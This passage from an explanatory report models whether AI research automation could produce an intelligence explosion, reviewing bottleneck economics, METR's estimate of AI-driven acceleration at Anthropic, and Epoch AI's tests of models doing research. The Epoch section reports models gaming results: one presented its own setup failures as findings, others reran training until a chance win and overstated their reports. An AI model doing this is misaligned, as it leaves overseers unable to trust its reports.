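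(direct effect of A on its own improvement) + (effect through C₁) + (change in how strongly A raises C₂) > 1

The third term is the percentage change in the elasticity of C₂ with respect to A when A rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so that algorithms improve faster and faster. If every 1 per cent rise in A also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.9. Growth in broad capabilities then slows while AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while messier fields lag.

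The same problem can arise within AI research. Checking whether a change makes a finished model run faster takes little compute, but testing a new architecture takes a lot. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts improving the other process.

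A narrow system might still overcome these limits by discovering an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples while they work. The narrow acceleration could then quickly become broad.

### How much a shortage would slow superintelligence

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but argues that progress would still accelerate. AI can learn from examples of human work until it reaches human level, but after that it has to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to make every later step harder by about the same proportion. If three steps would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each 50 per cent longer gives 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each step still takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

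This works only if AI can produce the data faster as it improves. If every step also needed six months of observations from factories or hospitals, no step could take less than six months, however capable the AI became.

Reed thinks such delays would add up to several years. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud to record the unwritten skills of chip-making, he expects that collecting enough recordings to start training would take months. He also expects that the first attempt would fail and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

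His example is more convincing for chip production than for software, where AI companies can record their own researchers and test many of the results within hours or days. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to delay the spread of superhuman ability to the physical world than to prevent a burst of progress in AI research. Reed replies that research also depends on skills such as judging which experiments are worth running, and that AI would be worst at inventing new approaches, which is what it would need most.

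## Research tasks that still need people

AI companies still leave several research jobs to people, including deciding which experiments are worth running. These jobs may take up only a small part of a researcher's week, but they can limit how fast the rest of the research goes.

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them for work that AI can do and 10 for work that only people can do. If AI does its part ten times as fast as before, the project takes 19 days, so research speeds up about fivefold. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. However good AI becomes at its 90 per cent, the whole can be at most ten times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

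speed-up = 1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

If people still do a share h of the work and AI makes the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up approaches 1/h as s grows without limit.

The ceiling rises as the human share shrinks, from 10 times when the share is 10 per cent to 100 times when it is 1 per cent. If the share halved every year, the ceiling would double every year. Hiring has had a similar effect, but in Jones's equation a steadily growing staff only keeps progress steady. For progress to accelerate, the human share would have to shrink faster.

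### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, who introduced that equation, has applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. They assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula is:

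output = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Ten units of each task give an output of 5. Raising one task to 1,000 units increases output to 9.9, and an infinite amount gives 10. Economists call the task that stays at 10 units a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti used this framework to work out how much automation contributed to American growth. Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

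They then projected the model forward, letting automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes go to infinity, but not until about 2060, because the explosion can't happen until the last weak links disappear.

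These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". The general point does not depend on this measurement. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones applies it to research, where computers can invert a matrix very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

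Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result. In their model, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

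The simulation assumes the most disputed step, that software research is fully automated and has no human tasks left. It better answers Jones and Tonetti's doubts about the rest of the economy, where very little automation is enough in the simulation. Much of the gap between six years and 2060 probably comes from the assumed pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti base on decades of economic history and Davidson and colleagues base on recent AI progress. Neither projection uses a measurement of how fast people's share of AI research is shrinking.

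### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, has tried to estimate it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) starts from the standard model's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, a weakness Ho and Whitfill also noticed.

Tadepalli divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI already does as a gain in efficiency, because he treats quality and cost within a task as interchangeable. In his model, compute means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and the amount is fixed.

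His formula shows why neither kind of progress is enough alone. The table gives total research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do by themselves, using his central value of 0.61 for σ:

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
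| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to an unlimited amount barely helps, because people still have to do the other half. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing when AI labour is only ten times human labour, because the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only way a fixed stock of chips can support more AI researchers.

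The ceilings in the bottom row are much higher than they would be under Amdahl's law. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, the limit is about 370 times, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law, where σ is 0. The limit is higher because a σ of 0.61 lets a company partly make up for scarce human work with more of everything else.

For acceleration to last, both kinds of progress have to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli writes the conditions as two returns:

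efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The exponents λ and β come from Jones's equation, where λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. A 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology increases AI labour by η per cent and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ per cent. Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns work the same way but count doublings of the ceiling set by human tasks. The lower of these two returns determines whether progress eventually speeds up.

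In this model, the share of research tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. An explosion can still happen despite these weak links, provided that their share shrinks quickly enough.

### Measuring the human share by task length

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories but releases only totals. He instead uses task length, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

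METR measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. To calculate how much a longer horizon reduces the share of work that still needs people, he also needs to know how much of the work consists of long tasks.

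He estimated this from 96 of METR's test tasks for which people's actual completion times are known. Among tasks longer than four hours, the share of working time spent on tasks above a given length is proportional to that length to the power −1.31. So each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent (1 − 2^(−1.31)) of the work still left to people.

Part of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of it to software. These are his inputs, with growth rates converted to yearly multiples:

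| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Exponent for task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |
| Growth of efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth of research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |

At the central values, capability returns are 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns are 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both are above 1, but both intervals include values below 1.

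Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, resulting in an explosion. The capability condition alone held in 37 per cent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy to give a precise one.

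### Why efficiency is the likelier limit

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. At the central values, AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold, so efficiency grows only slightly faster than the research effort behind it. The margin is far wider for capability, where software progress alone cuts the human share of tasks by more than two-thirds a year, which raises the ceiling about 19-fold.

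The efficiency figure is also the least certain. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better chips, that cost fell 3.2-fold a year. Using this estimate alone would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.36. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and using it alone would lower the returns to about 0.1.

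Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress could therefore concentrate on efficiency. At his central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved.

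The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be a tighter limit than either of the two it includes. If an AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would treat this only as an efficiency gain on that task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

The capability estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that length is what makes a research task hard for AI. METR's test tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and only 15 of the 96 take people more than four hours. When Tadepalli fitted the exponent to all tasks longer than one hour, it fell to 0.52. At that value, each doubling of the horizon would remove only 30 per cent of the remaining human work. AI may still be unable to do some tasks that take a good researcher a few minutes, such as noticing that a result is too odd to be true, long after it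 can write code for days.

If 5 per cent of research tasks stayed human permanently for reasons like this, lasting acceleration would be impossible. Research effort could reach at most 20 times that of the human staff if σ were 0, but about 2,200 times if σ were 0.61, which leaves room for a very large burst. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, and Tadepalli took his central value from a model of the whole economy.

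### What AI still does poorly in research

In October, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's work, giving them 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch AI's requirements for employees. They did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

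In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have spotted the mistake in minutes.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for a system meant to choose among ideas.

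An earlier Epoch AI experiment tested models on a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a post-training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's gains, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods.

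Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated the results in their reports. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still could not match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to come up with.

These tests are small, and Epoch AI's work differs from research inside a company that builds AI. Progress is also fast. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. The remaining failures matter because they are in choosing ideas and judging results, and the length of a task is a poor guide to how hard those are.

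### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks such problems will keep recurring. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will offset much of the gain. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One obstacle to automating AI research is that AI systems are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together without making anything else worse. Lambert recalls that AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically finding better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace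 the top researchers soon.

Another is that extra AI agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents based on similar models also tend to find similar solutions. Lambert's third source is company politics, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars of computing power.

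A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The shortage of tasks for agents may well be temporary, since an AI system could assign the tasks, although Lambert expects AI systems to run into the same limit when they do. Friction would change the estimates of r only if it were worse than in the past. Human researchers duplicate each other's work too, and Tadepalli's returns compare actual progress with actual growth in staff, so they already include whatever was lost to friction as AI companies more than doubled their workforces each year.

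AI agents could nevertheless be harder to coordinate than people. Thousands of copies of one model are less varied than thousands of scientists, and Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents reported. If each report took an hour to check, a thousand reports would take people a thousand hours, and adding more agents would increase that work. More honest and reliable models would need less checking.

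Lambert does not consider company politics a large source of friction, but it is the source least likely to disappear as AI improves, because a company can choose to keep people in charge of its chips even after AI could allocate them better.

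## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

METR estimates that the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has roughly doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. If that is right, it suggests that friction and unautomated work have not cancelled out most of what AI adds to research. But much of the evidence is secret, and the public evidence is also consistent with a considerably smaller effect.

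### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the data covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

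The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate is 1.4, which would mean about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace in a year. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure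 nearer 1.3 or 3.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not make a stronger case than the public evidence.

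Bot Mutiny also lists some problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

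Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

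The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

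### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

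Hiring is an obvious possible cause of the acceleration. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. dprkay also redrew METR's graph in several ways. METR fits one steeper line to the scores since October 2025, rising by about 29 points a year, but the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one.

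Such a jump would be weaker evidence of faster research, because a company can get a one-time jump by building a bigger model. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the first Mythos model, was still close to the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a jump with no change in slope. But adding the unreleased models makes that reading untenable and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. dprkay concludes that progress is now about twice as fast as before but was probably closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

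New training methods can also speed up progress, even when AI does not automate research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes much of their effect. That makes them unlikely to explain the later speed-up, though another such advance could.

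METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR's guess about the cause is right, AI has produced most of this acceleration by assisting human researchers.

### What the companies count

Companies publish figures on AI's work that sound much more dramatic than a doubling. Alphabet says AI generates half of Google's new code. That does not mean Google's programmers work twice as fast, because AI may be writing the easiest half, or code that nobody would otherwise have written. But the figure also leaves out help that produces no code, such as explaining an error or monitoring a training run.

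In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this means for research as a whole. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work were equally important, and only coding had changed, the substitution formula with σ = 1 gives a productivity gain of about 2.8 times per researcher (the square root of eight). Kwa's own models all put the gain from coding agents above two times. Others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that code is as concise, and each line as useful, as before 2025. If AI uses three lines where a person used one, much of the eightfold increase disappears.

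OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, the total running time of agents in the company's research organisation was still below total human working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how quickly this spending has grown.

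These figures measure effort and cost, which could rise without any increase in useful research. For example, an agent can spend eight hours on a mistake. Spending that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, far more than anyone thinks OpenAI's research is speeding up. In the six months before the report, agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record high, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown too.

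Some of OpenAI's evidence is less impressive but easier to interpret. AI seems to have removed a real delay, the wait for help from colleagues. Several teams held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help on one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to.

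Amdahl's law limits how much such gains speed up the whole process. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one frequently used calculation in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on research automation. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which is doubtful if people are keeping the hardest ones for themselves.

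### Asking researchers how much faster they work

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for many things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher who can now make ten charts in the time one used to take may need only two of them. Respondents put the gain in value from AI at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027.

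Estimates from inside Anthropic are much higher. An estimate of 4x for Mythos circulated in April, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12x for the models staff now use internally.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers. The company's February risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that respondents to this kind of survey find it hard to judge their own productivity. These problems can bias the results in either direction, so the February survey could have understated how advanced automation was, and a claim of 12 times could just as easily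 be far too high.

Experiments on how much AI speeds up developers have become difficult to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. METR began another trial that August with more developers and newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do even some of their tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the trial underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure working time reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

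### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should become more frequent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records from before and after January 2026, using AI agents to gather and analyse the data. The clearest increase was in software vulnerabilities:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown |
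|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 10 per cent more vulnerabilities exploited by attackers than in the previous six months, while the total number of recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent.

Mathematics also sped up, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers to the main online archive roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers includes trivial ones. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. These records end in August 2026, before AI systems produced a series of much larger results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that autumn, so they understate the acceleration.

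METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, the field most like AI research. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five of the recorded contributions, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became only 0.6 per cent faster in its 2025 release, after gains of about 9 to 13 per cent in each of the three years before.

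This counts against the view that AI has transformed the search for better algorithms, and METR calls it something of a puzzle. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities than to look for better algorithms. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic deliberately limits how much one of its public models helps with building frontier language models. The public record is therefore only weak evidence against a speed-up inside the companies.

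### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Her reasoning has four steps:

| Step | Main assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities advance faster | The index tracks growth in effective compute | 2 times |
| Software must advance faster still | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2 to 3 times |
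| Research labour must rise more again | Labour and experimental compute are equally important, with σ at 1 | 4 to 9 times |
| Easy ideas run out sooner | Human staff grow no faster than before | about 10 times |

If larger training runs and better software each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training runs are still growing at the same rate, software must progress three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it must progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the total speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

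Better software needs experiments as well as labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 1, they have equal weights, and experiments are held fixed, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the effort takes four to nine times the labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the pace. Cotra therefore estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed.

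She compares the effect to giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because people in larger teams duplicate each other's work.

An earlier estimate gives a similar ratio. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that staff working four times as fast would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. At the same ratio, staff would have to work between five and six times as fast to double the pace of progress, before allowing for ideas running out. The two estimates are not independent, because Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling. However, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so he did not set out to explain a doubling.

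Cotra's result is very sensitive to its inputs. If METR's figure of 1.4 is right, AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, and software used to supply half of all progress, then software would be advancing about 1.6 times as fast because of AI. To produce that speed-up, labour would need to be only about 2.7 times as productive, before allowing for ideas running out.

Speeding up software progress takes much more labour if labour and compute are poor substitutes. Tripling the pace takes nine times the labour if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, but about 42 times if σ is 0.67.

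The allowance for ideas running out could matter even more. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and has now advanced twice as fast for six months, making it about 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been. With r at 1 and progress proportional to research effort, the company needs 1.7 times the effort to make up for the harder problems, and twice that to keep up the doubled pace. The total is about 3.5 times the effort, or 12 times the labour. If software has advanced 2.5 times as fast, the same calculation gives 32 times the labour.

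If AI has doubled the pace of progress, ten times is therefore a reasonable guess, though anything from about three to 30 times is defensible. Cotra finds it striking that staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, but given METR's experience with such reports, the agreement adds little support for the guess.

### Why a faster pace may not sustain itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one.

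Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a model one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came out.

The threshold is so high because research gets harder as AI improves, and a gain of 9 per cent offsets only part of the added difficulty. If the number of people and chips stayed fixed, progress would slow by about 5 per cent with each point, and would be about 40 per cent slower after ten points.

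Anthropic was adding staff and chips while METR was measuring its progress. AI can therefore double the pace of progress at a growing company and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. A tool that permanently doubled researchers' productivity would speed up progress at once, but the pace would then drift back towards its old level unless the tool kept improving.

Even Cotra's tenfold figure is compatible with a loop below the threshold. A tenfold increase in labour, spread over the 29 points that METR's trend line gains in a year, is about 8 per cent a point. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's have different scales. Some of the increase came before October 2025, which would make the gain per point smaller.

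However, Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, so the average may understate the current gain. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their 9 per cent figure also relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, and the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

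In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI research. He illustrates the loop's strength with Cunningham and colleagues' model, but by their figures it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9). Their more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, since a modest error in the data could close a gap of that size.

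Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings six weeks later weaken that claim, though a doubled pace is still short of runaway acceleration. His argument that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has been adding staff and compute all along. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

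The clearest test would be whether progress kept speeding up at a leading company that had stopped hiring and buying chips. A single year of faster progress at a growing company is not enough evidence either way.

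## Whether one developer could pull ahead of all the others

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a competitor three months behind Anthropic has twice as much progress to make up as it would have had at the old pace. Whether one developer could leave all the others behind depends on how sharply progress accelerates and how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

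### From a lead in time to a lead in ability

Suppose that two developers follow exactly the same path, one of them three months behind. The rival is now where the leader was three months ago, so the leader's advantage is whatever it has gained since then. If ability doubles every six months, this gives:

leader's ability / rival's ability = 2^(3/6) = 1.41

The ratio stays at 1.41 for as long as growth stays exponential. Under hyperbolic growth, the best-known kind of singular growth, ability in the simplest case is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months left until the curve turns vertical. When the leader has m months left, the rival has m + 3, so:

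leader's ability / rival's ability = (m + 3)/m = 1 + 3/m

This formula corresponds to Jones's equation with AI doing all the research and λ−β equal to 1. For other positive values of λ−β, the ratio is (1 + 3/m) to the power 1/(λ−β). The last column of the table uses 0.39, the average that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

| Months until the leader's curve turns vertical | Doubling every six months | Hyperbolic, λ−β = 1 | Hyperbolic, λ−β = 0.39 |
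|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 35 |

At twelve months, the simple hyperbola is still growing more slowly than the exponential, so the leader's advantage is smaller. The last column has the largest ratios because a curve that bends less must already be rising faster to turn vertical on the same date.

Ord warns that such a widening gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But a minimum time per generation limits the ratio between the leader's ability and a rival's. If each generation doubles ability and takes at least a month, a developer with a three-month lead is at most eight times as capable as its rival.

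The rival also stays exactly three months behind. If the leader's progress slows because good ideas run out, the rival reaches the same level three months later and the advantage disappears. A lead on this path is therefore temporary, however large it becomes, unless the leader uses it to hold the rival back or to gain something that the rival can't get by waiting.

More chips can also make up for worse software. If better software means more efficient software, a rival with four times as many chips could run as many AI researchers as a leader whose software is four times as efficient.

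### What widens a lead and what narrows it

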